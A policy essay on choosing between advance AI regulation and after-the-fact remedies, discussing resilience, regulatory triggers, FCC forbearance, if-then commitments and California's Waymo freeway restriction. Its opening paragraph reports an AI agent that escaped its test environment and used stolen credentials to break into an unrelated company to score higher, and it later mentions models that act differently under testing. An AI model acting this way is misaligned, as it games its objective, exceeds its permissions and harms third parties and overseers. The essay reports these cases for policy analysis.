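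In April 2026, Anthropic announced that the cyber capabilities of its model Claude Mythos Preview made it too dangerous to release publicly (Pradhan, 2026, *The Making of a Mythos*). The model had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems. An attack may not need a malicious user. Hilbert describes an agent that its testers ran without the usual safety filters. To score higher on the test, it escaped its test environment and used stolen credentials to break into an unrelated company, taking about 17,600 known actions over four and a half days.

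Some advance duties on the most capable models therefore seem justified, such as testing them for these abilities and reporting intrusions. Government restrictions on who can use such models are more contested, because defenders need models that are good at finding flaws as much as attackers do. Pradhan objects that selective access leaves some countries less protected, and urges India to modernise or replace its old systems.

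In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main approach to catastrophic AI risks should be resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They would also make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in its own right. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their four groups of measures: protecting democratic institutions, building the skills that defences require, taking steps that help however AI develops, and preparing for a future in which AI stays under human control.

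The 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* compares resilience with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous models out of the wrong hands. Nonproliferation depends on a single barrier, so one leaked model can defeat it, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. Downes summarises three further objections to extraordinary intervention: it restricts people because of harms nobody has yet demonstrated, burdens people who are not directly responsible, and bypasses the normal processes of government.

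Resilience is a useful addition to the choice between rules and lawsuits because it reduces the harm itself. If a hospital can restore its records from an offline backup within a day, an attack that might have killed patients causes only expense and disruption. Enough of this work could move a risk out of the catastrophic group. But many hospitals and water companies will not pay for better defences unless a government pays or compels them, and compelling them is still advance regulation, though of them rather than of AI developers. Making software sellers liable for careless security would also help, since American courts have hardly begun to do so.

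The objection to acting on undemonstrated harms is sound for most risks but weak for catastrophes, because a catastrophic harm would be demonstrated only when it happened. Resilience needs many more people to act than nonproliferation does, and the Knight First Amendment Institute essay itself blames "sclerosis in the federal government" for part of the lack of investment. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly. If that critique is right, attackers may have better tools before most organisations have fixed their systems.

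The two approaches can work together, since restricting a model for a few months gives defenders time to fix the flaws it finds. A temporary restriction is also easier to justify than a permanent one, as long as defenders use the time for this.

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is less relevant to the other four risks. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, points out that their argument does not extend to laws on present harms such as deepfakes. A rejected job applicant can do little to become more resilient to a biased hiring tool.

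### Objections to the criteria

Seven harms are so few that somebody choosing among nine features could find several different rules that fit them all. Hindsight also affected the scores. In 1999 the Working Group would probably have said that swap dealers could pay what they owed, so the test might have approved the exclusion that later failed. Historians write more about famous failures than about risks that governments left alone without incident, which makes restraint look worse than it is.

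Most of the criteria don't come from the cases. Shavell set out the main ones in the 1980s, before Section 230 or credit default swaps existed. The cases mainly illustrate how a remedy can fail. This gives some reason to trust the criteria, but much less reason to trust any particular score based on them. Officials could improve the evidence by scoring current risks, publishing their reasons and checking in a few years whether they were right.

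Another objection is that compensation can replace a lost salary, but it doesn't undo discrimination or make private information private again. Courts have other tools, such as the Munich injunction, and fines can deter violations even when damages don't repair the harm. But a company's ability to pay should never count as proof that the victim has recovered.

In a related criticism, Kaminski argues that advance risk regulation tries to fix technologies that perhaps nobody should use, and that it can overlook marginalised people and disguise political decisions as technical ones. The comparison of costs in the ordered test has the same weakness. Some uses of AI may be unacceptable however cheaply a company could make them safer, as EU legislators largely decided about software that reads workers' emotions. Legislatures should make such decisions openly, as questions of rights, before anyone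 compares costs.

Lobbyists will also try to get officials to apply the criteria in their clients' favor. A company that wants to avoid advance regulation will describe its harms as visible and easily repaired, while an established company that wants to keep out rivals may exaggerate the danger. Kaminski warns that efforts to make risk regulation more responsive can let the regulated industry capture it. Officials can limit this by asking what has happened instead of what could happen. For example, they can ask how many victims have sued, how long it took and how much they collected, rather than whether victims could sue, which a good lawyer can argue either way. Outsiders can check these facts, although confidential settlements and private arbitration often hide them.

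## Signals that should move a risk to advance regulation, or back

A government that leaves a risk to the courts relies on lawsuits to keep up with the harm. The Working Group's reasons for leaving swaps alone were mostly sound in 1999, but they became less so as the market changed, and nobody had a duty to check whether they still held. Officials can reduce this danger by naming in advance the evidence that would make them reclassify a risk, that is, move it from after-the-fact remedies to advance regulation, or back. A trigger is an event or threshold, chosen beforehand, that starts such a move or at least a formal review.

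### What to measure

The case for regulating a risk in advance may change if evidence shows that the harm is getting worse, the remedy is failing, the technology has changed, or companies keep causing the same harm after learning about it.

| Signal | Measurable indicator | Who holds the data | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| The harm becomes more severe, widespread or permanent | Deaths and serious injuries, in total and per million users; share of victims who have not recovered after a year | Hospitals, police, companies | Publicity increases reporting; more users mean more cases |
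| The remedy fails | Share of court awards that victims collect; share of suits barred before a ruling on the company's conduct; insurers' exclusions | Courts, bankruptcy trustees, insurance regulators | Settlements and arbitration are often secret; some barred suits were weak anyway |
| The technology changes | Scores on tests of dangerous capabilities; number of users | Developers, outside testers, app stores | Models may behave differently in tests; many users may barely use the product |
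| Companies do not respond | Days from first complaint to a fix; repeats of the same failure after the fix | Companies' complaint records, regulators | Better detection can look like more failures |

Officials need to know both the total harm and the rate per user. A product that seriously injures one in every million users will injure two people if it has 2 million users and 200 if it has 200 million. The risk to each user is the same, but the larger total may justify the fixed cost of a rule.

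Signs that the remedy is failing are easy to misread. A lack of lawsuits could mean that the product hurts few people or that its victims can't sue. To tell which, officials need a separate estimate of the harm, such as the one Wong and colleagues obtained from hospital records when they tested Epic's sepsis model. Withdrawal by insurers is ambiguous too, because insurers exclude both risks they can't price and risks they know are high. The recent exclusions for generative AI don't show that it is dangerous, but they do make a small company less likely to be able to pay its victims.

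Measured capability is the only one of these signals that can appear before any harm occurs, so it matters most for catastrophes. It is also the furthest removed from harm, since a dangerous model may never be used for an attack. A failure that recurs after an attempted fix is probably the most persuasive signal. The case for relying on lawsuits depends on companies learning from their accidents, and a company that repeats a failure has either not learned or had too little reason to.

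Regulators need different evidence to move a risk back to after-the-fact remedies. If a licensed product has injured nobody for five years, it may be harmless, or the licence conditions may be working. NIH had better grounds for relaxing its guidelines on recombinant DNA, because scientists had directly tested one of the dangers people feared. Where no such experiment is possible, a regulator could lift a rule in one region and compare the results with those in other regions.

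### From a measurement to a decision

An indicator has little effect unless somebody has to act on it. The European Commission's first annual review under the AI Act flagged several worrying uses but set no threshold for any of them. A complete trigger for unwanted purchases by AI shopping agents might work like this:

1. **Measurement.** Every quarter, providers with more than a million users report how many refund requests they received and how many they settled within 30 days.
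2. **Threshold.** More than 20% of requests remain unsettled after 30 days in two consecutive quarters.
3. **Decision-maker.** The consumer protection agency must decide whether to make refunds compulsory.
4. **Deadline.** It has six months.
5. **Default.** If it misses the deadline, a refund duty already written into the law takes effect.

Requiring two bad quarters prevents a single faulty update from starting the process. Providers could still manipulate the figures, for example by making refund requests hard to submit, so the agency would need to survey some customers itself. The 20% threshold is a judgement, and others could reasonably set it higher or lower. Agreeing on a number is easier before anyone knows which companies will exceed it.

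The default matters most when the decision-maker is divided or under pressure. American telecommunications law has such a default, and it has produced at least one strange result.

### The telecommunications forbearance test

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates American telephone and internet companies. Since 1996 it has had to stop applying a rule to a telecommunications company or service, which the law calls forbearance, if the facts meet a written test. Under the U.S. Code's *Competition in provision of telecommunications service*, the FCC must find that:

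- enforcing the rule is not necessary to keep charges and practices reasonable and free of unreasonable discrimination;
- enforcing it is not necessary to protect consumers;
- forbearance is consistent with the public interest, taking into account its effect on competition.

The FCC's power to forbear, meaning to stop applying a rule, is a good model for moving a risk out of advance regulation. The FCC has to consider whether the rule is still needed, which a clean safety record alone can't show. It can also forbear in only some geographic markets, so it could in principle compare places with and without the rule.

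A company can petition the FCC for forbearance. The FCC has a year to decide, which it can extend by 90 days. If it does not deny the petition in time, the law treats the petition as granted. In December 2004 Verizon asked the FCC to exempt its high-capacity broadband services from common-carrier regulation, which requires a company to serve customers on reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. The deadline passed on 19 March 2006 without a decision, as RCR Wireless' *FCC inaction frees Verizon's wired broadband service from common-carrier rules* reports.

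With one of its five seats vacant, the FCC split 2–2 on a draft that would have granted only part of Verizon's request. The deadline then passed without a decision, so Verizon received everything it had asked for. Its competitors sued and lost. In *Sprint Nextel Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (2007), the D.C. Circuit held that it had no agency decision to review, because Congress itself had granted the petition through the deadline. The judges acknowledged that this left them unable to review "what may be the hardest cases."

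A default grant has the main weakness of inaction, because nobody has to write down reasons that others could later check. A mistake is also harder to correct locally, because states are barred from enforcing a provision once the FCC has decided to forbear from it. But the deadline does prevent an agency from keeping an obsolete rule for years by never answering the petition.

When an agency fails to decide, a sensible default depends on which mistake is harder to undo. The default matters little for a rule on small purchase errors, because either result is easy to correct. But if the undecided question is whether a model could help someone cause a catastrophe, the precaution should stay in place. For AI, the forbearance test would also need a question about third parties, because competition may protect customers who can compare products but does little for a pedestrian or for a hospital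 that an AI agent breaks into.

### Broadband and the cost of changing course

The FCC's forbearance power applies to telecommunications services, and between 2015 and 2024 the agency changed its position three times on whether broadband was one. That classification would subject broadband to common-carrier regulation, which it would largely escape as an "information service". The dispute was mostly about net neutrality rules, which stop internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites.

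According to the Sixth Circuit's *In re MCP No. 185* (2025), the FCC treated internet access as an information service for almost 20 years after the 1996 law. It reclassified broadband as a telecommunications service in 2015, then reversed itself in 2018 and again in 2024. Each change came under a different president, while the law's wording stayed the same. Courts upheld the 2015 and 2018 orders, although they contradicted each other, because judges then deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that deference in June 2024. In January 2025 the Sixth Circuit decided for itself that broadband is an information service, to "end the FCC's vacillations".

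The rules in force changed less often than the orders did. The 2024 order never took full effect because the court suspended it in August. The FCC had also used forbearance to waive most common-carrier requirements. One judge calculated that the lighter classification had applied for 25 of the previous 28 years. Much of the cost of instability would therefore come from companies' expectations.

Nobody has measured that cost convincingly. In *Net Neutrality, Reclassification and Investment*, the economist George Ford estimated that telecommunications investment from 2011 to 2015 was 20–30% lower than it would otherwise have been, or about $30 billion to $40 billion a year. Most of that period came before the 2015 order, so the estimate mainly concerns the prospect of reclassification. FCC staff later said that some of Ford's results no longer held after the government data were revised. The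 Phoenix Center, where Ford works, disputes how the staff checked them. Another paper, *Net Neutrality*, describes the earlier research as inadequate because it covered too short a period and had methodological problems.

*Regulation and Investment* separates uncertainty about what regulators will do from uncertainty about what their rules will achieve. Experience gradually reduces uncertainty about a rule's effects, but it does little to help a company predict a policy reversal that depends on an election. A published trigger could help, because the company could see how close the evidence was to the threshold.

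The Sixth Circuit's ruling created stability by preventing the FCC from reclassifying broadband under the present law, even if it finds new evidence of harm. Any change must now come from Congress. State net neutrality laws remain in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Sixth Circuit Tosses Net Neutrality*. If legislators want an agency to move AI risks between groups, they should grant that power explicitly and list the facts that justify using it. Article 7 of the EU's AI Act does this, as does the law that lets the FDA bring excluded software back under review.

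### Triggers, reviews, sunset clauses and if-then commitments

Governments have several ways to force a decision about an old classification, and the most important difference between them is what happens if officials do nothing.

| Design | What starts it | Result if nobody acts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic trigger | A measured threshold | The prepared change takes effect | A poor measure leads to a poor decision |
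| Mandatory review | A date | Nothing changes | Officials can publish a report and move on |
| Sunset clause | A date | The rule or exemption ends | The date may have nothing to do with the evidence |
| If-then commitment | A measured capability | The developer must hold the model back, if it keeps its promise | The developer often tests itself and can revise the promise |

A mandatory review can be stronger than the table suggests if the law requires action on its findings. The FCC has to review its telecommunications rules every two years and repeal or modify any that competition has made unnecessary. But it doesn't have to consider whether a service needs more regulation, which a balanced review would also require.

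A sunset clause leaves those who benefit from a provision to persuade legislators to renew it. For an exemption such as Section 230, which had no expiry date, that would be the industry, while for a safeguard it is the people protected. Congress set certain safeguards on long-distance telephone service to expire after three years unless the FCC extended them. The FCC let them lapse for Verizon without explanation, and the D.C. Circuit held that it did not have to give one. For AI, sunset clauses seem better suited to exemptions and immunities, whose beneficiaries can usually afford to argue for renewal.

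The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes if-then commitments as promises that if an AI model has a particular capability, particular protections must be in place. For example, a developer might promise to secure a model against theft if tests show that it could guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Karnofsky (2024), also writing for the Carnegie Endowment, includes a promise to delay deployment if necessary. These commitments allow people who disagree about when such capabilities will arrive to agree on how to respond if they do, without slowing harmless models in the meantime.

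A commitment to act on a signal can fail because nobody keeps it. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines a commitment written in 2020 to pause development if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned. It argues that models have since met or nearly met such conditions, so companies should pause now. The model intrusions of 2026 support the claim about behaviour. But companies made no such commitment in 2020, and a condition that vague would also cover trivial failures. The argument is more convincing as a warning that a threshold can seem less alarming once a model has reached it. A commitment is harder to reinterpret if it names the test, the score and an outside tester.

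*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* calls for powerful countries to make such commitments to one another. One objection is that the countries would "race to the brink" and then have to hope they could stop. This objection is strong if the threshold is the point at which a model becomes dangerous, because governments and companies need time to respond, but weaker if the threshold is set low enough to give them that time.

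### How delay changes the threshold

Suppose the number of people exposed to a risk doubles every six months, and that noticing the problem and passing a law take 24 months together. Exposure doubles four times in that period, so by the time the law takes effect it has grown sixteenfold (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). In general,

threshold = limit ÷ 2^(delay ÷ doubling time),

where the limit is the highest exposure the government is willing to accept without a rule. If the limit is 8 million users, the threshold should be as follows.

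| Delay before a rule takes effect | Growth during the delay | Right threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 2% | 7.8 million users |
| 6 months | Twofold | 4 million users |
| 12 months | Fourfold | 2 million users |
| 24 months | Sixteenfold | 500,000 users |

If a government waited until 8 million people were using the product, 128 million would be using it by the time the law took effect. Old data cause the same problem. The newest incidents in the European Commission's review were about a year old when the review came out, and a use growing at this rate would quadruple in that time.

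The threshold is sensitive to the growth rate. If exposure doubles every four months instead of six, it grows 64-fold in two years, and the threshold falls to 125,000 users. Growth slows as a product runs out of new customers, so the formula exaggerates the urgency for a product that most people already use.

A low threshold causes more false alarms. Suppose 100 products reach 500,000 users, and five of them will cause serious harm. A needless rule costs $20 million per product, while acting too late on a dangerous product costs $180 million more than acting in time. Regulating all 100 immediately would waste $1.9 billion on the 95 harmless ones to save $900 million on the other five. At these costs, an immediate rule is worthwhile only if the chance of serious harm is above 10%, and here it is 5%.

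The better response is to start preparing at the early threshold. At 500,000 users, the government could require reports, commission tests and draft a rule, which might take 18 of the 24 months. If the product has grown to 4 million users by then, officials can decide with much better evidence and have six months left to put the rule into effect before the limit. If preparation cost $2 million per product, the total would be $200 million, and it would pay for itself if it led to timely action on two of the five dangerous products. Many of the harmless products would never need a rule, and some would stop growing long before officials had to decide.

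False alarms also cost less when a decision is narrow and easy to reverse. If a needless restriction costs $2 million instead of $20 million, acting is worthwhile at a probability of just over 1%. This is a good reason to give regulators powers they can use in part and withdraw quickly.

### California's freeway restriction on Waymo

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used a power of this kind in November 2026. On 5 November, three driverless Waymo taxis entered a closed construction area on a freeway south of San Francisco. Another Waymo tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides everywhere else too, but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets.

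The process took longer than the six days between the construction incident and the November order. KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'* (2026) explains that similar incidents on 18 May, nearly six months before the order, had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Waymo gradually brought freeway rides back from late July, and the failures happened again. The order therefore relied heavily on the fourth kind of signal, repetition after an attempted fix.

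The California DMV had also done the slow legal work beforehand. It proposed rules in *Article 3.8 Express Terms* (2025) and adopted the final version about a year later, on 28 April 2026. *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that the DMV could now impose targeted limits on a company's fleet size, locations, speed or operation in bad weather, so it could keep Waymo off freeways without shutting down the whole service.

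Under the California DMV's *Order to Adopt Article 3.8 Regulations*, the agency can restrict a permit immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard". The company has five days to request a hearing, which must take place within 21 days of the request, and the restriction continues in the meantime. The agency must lift the restriction once the company convinces it that the problem is solved. The default here favours caution, whereas a tied vote at the FCC favoured Verizon. That seems right when construction workers are standing in the road, although it gives an overcautious agency considerable power. The phrase "imminent hazard" also leaves more to the agency's judgement than a numerical threshold would.

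Waymo can argue that this was a false alarm. It says the recent incidents caused no collisions or injuries. It also calculates that its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles. If that figure held on freeways, replacing Waymo's freeway trips with human-driven ones would lead to more than five times as many injury crashes on those trips.

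But Waymo began offering passengers freeway trips in California only in November 2025, so its record probably reflects mostly ordinary streets. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, points out that the company keeps changing its software and vehicles, which makes its past record an uncertain guide to their safety now. Cars with an excellent average record can still have a specific fault, and this one endangers workers who never chose to ride in a Waymo. The restriction seems justified because Waymo can get it lifted by showing that it has fixed the fault, and because it covered only the roads where the fault appeared, whereas a ban on all Waymo's cars would have been much harder to defend.

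Regulators can't act this quickly on most AI products. Waymo already needed a permit, so the DMV could restrict it without a new law. No state agency had comparable power over companion chatbots when the first deaths occurred. A legislature that chooses not to regulate in advance could still give an agency powers that it could use only after specified evidence appeared. Companies would need no licence in the meantime.

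### Incident reporting as the minimum

Most of these signals depend on information that companies hold. If companies don't have to report incidents, officials must rely on journalists, lawsuits and voluntary disclosures. But a duty to report is a light form of advance regulation, because it applies before the company has harmed anyone. A government that rules out all advance duties therefore can't rely on most of these signals.

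The strongest argument for this duty is that restraint is hard to justify if nobody can find out whether it is working. The FDA has not used its power over excluded software, and the makers don't have to report the injuries that might justify using it. Reporting also shortens the delay. In the example above, cutting detection time by six months would reduce the growth in exposure from sixteenfold to eightfold, halving the number of people at risk when the rule takes effect. A reporting duty doesn't require agreement about which safeguards work, and the reports can also provide evidence for leaving a risk alone.

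Opponents of incident reporting have several good objections. A small company may have to pay lawyers to decide what counts as an incident. If the definition is broad, the agency will receive thousands of trivial reports and may miss the important one. Careful companies look worse than careless ones because they find more problems. Reports can become evidence in lawsuits, which gives companies a reason not to investigate. Supporters of permissionless innovation can reasonably suspect that officials who collect data on a technology will eventually find a reason to regulate it.

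Better design can answer some of these objections. The duty could apply only above a certain number of users and only to a short list of serious events. Incident-reporting laws for frontier models already set both kinds of limit, but they base the threshold on computing power or revenue instead of users. To encourage investigation, legislators could keep a company's own analysis of an incident out of court while still letting victims obtain the underlying facts, such as chat logs. Regulators should compare companies only after checking how hard each one looks for problems.

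The definition shouldn't be too narrow either. A duty to report only collisions would have missed the Waymo incidents, because no one crashed. California's rules also let police officers issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must pass the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, which gives the DMV information that originates outside the company.

Some harms will not appear in incident reports, however well legislators define an incident. A hiring tool that rejects slightly too many older applicants produces no single event to report, and neither does an AI tutor that leaves children worse at mathematics. Finding these harms takes group statistics or controlled trials, and a government could pay for some of this research without placing any duty on companies.

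Some AI risks don't need even mandatory reporting. If a shopping agent orders too many printer cartridges, the customer notices, and a consumer agency can learn enough from complaints and surveys unless customers start having trouble getting refunds. The case for mandatory reporting is strong when victims can't see the harm or its cause, when exposure is growing faster than a legislature can act, or when a small failure could be an early sign of a catastrophe. In those cases, a government that rejects even a reporting requirement should explain how else it expects to find out if the risk needs advance regulation after all.
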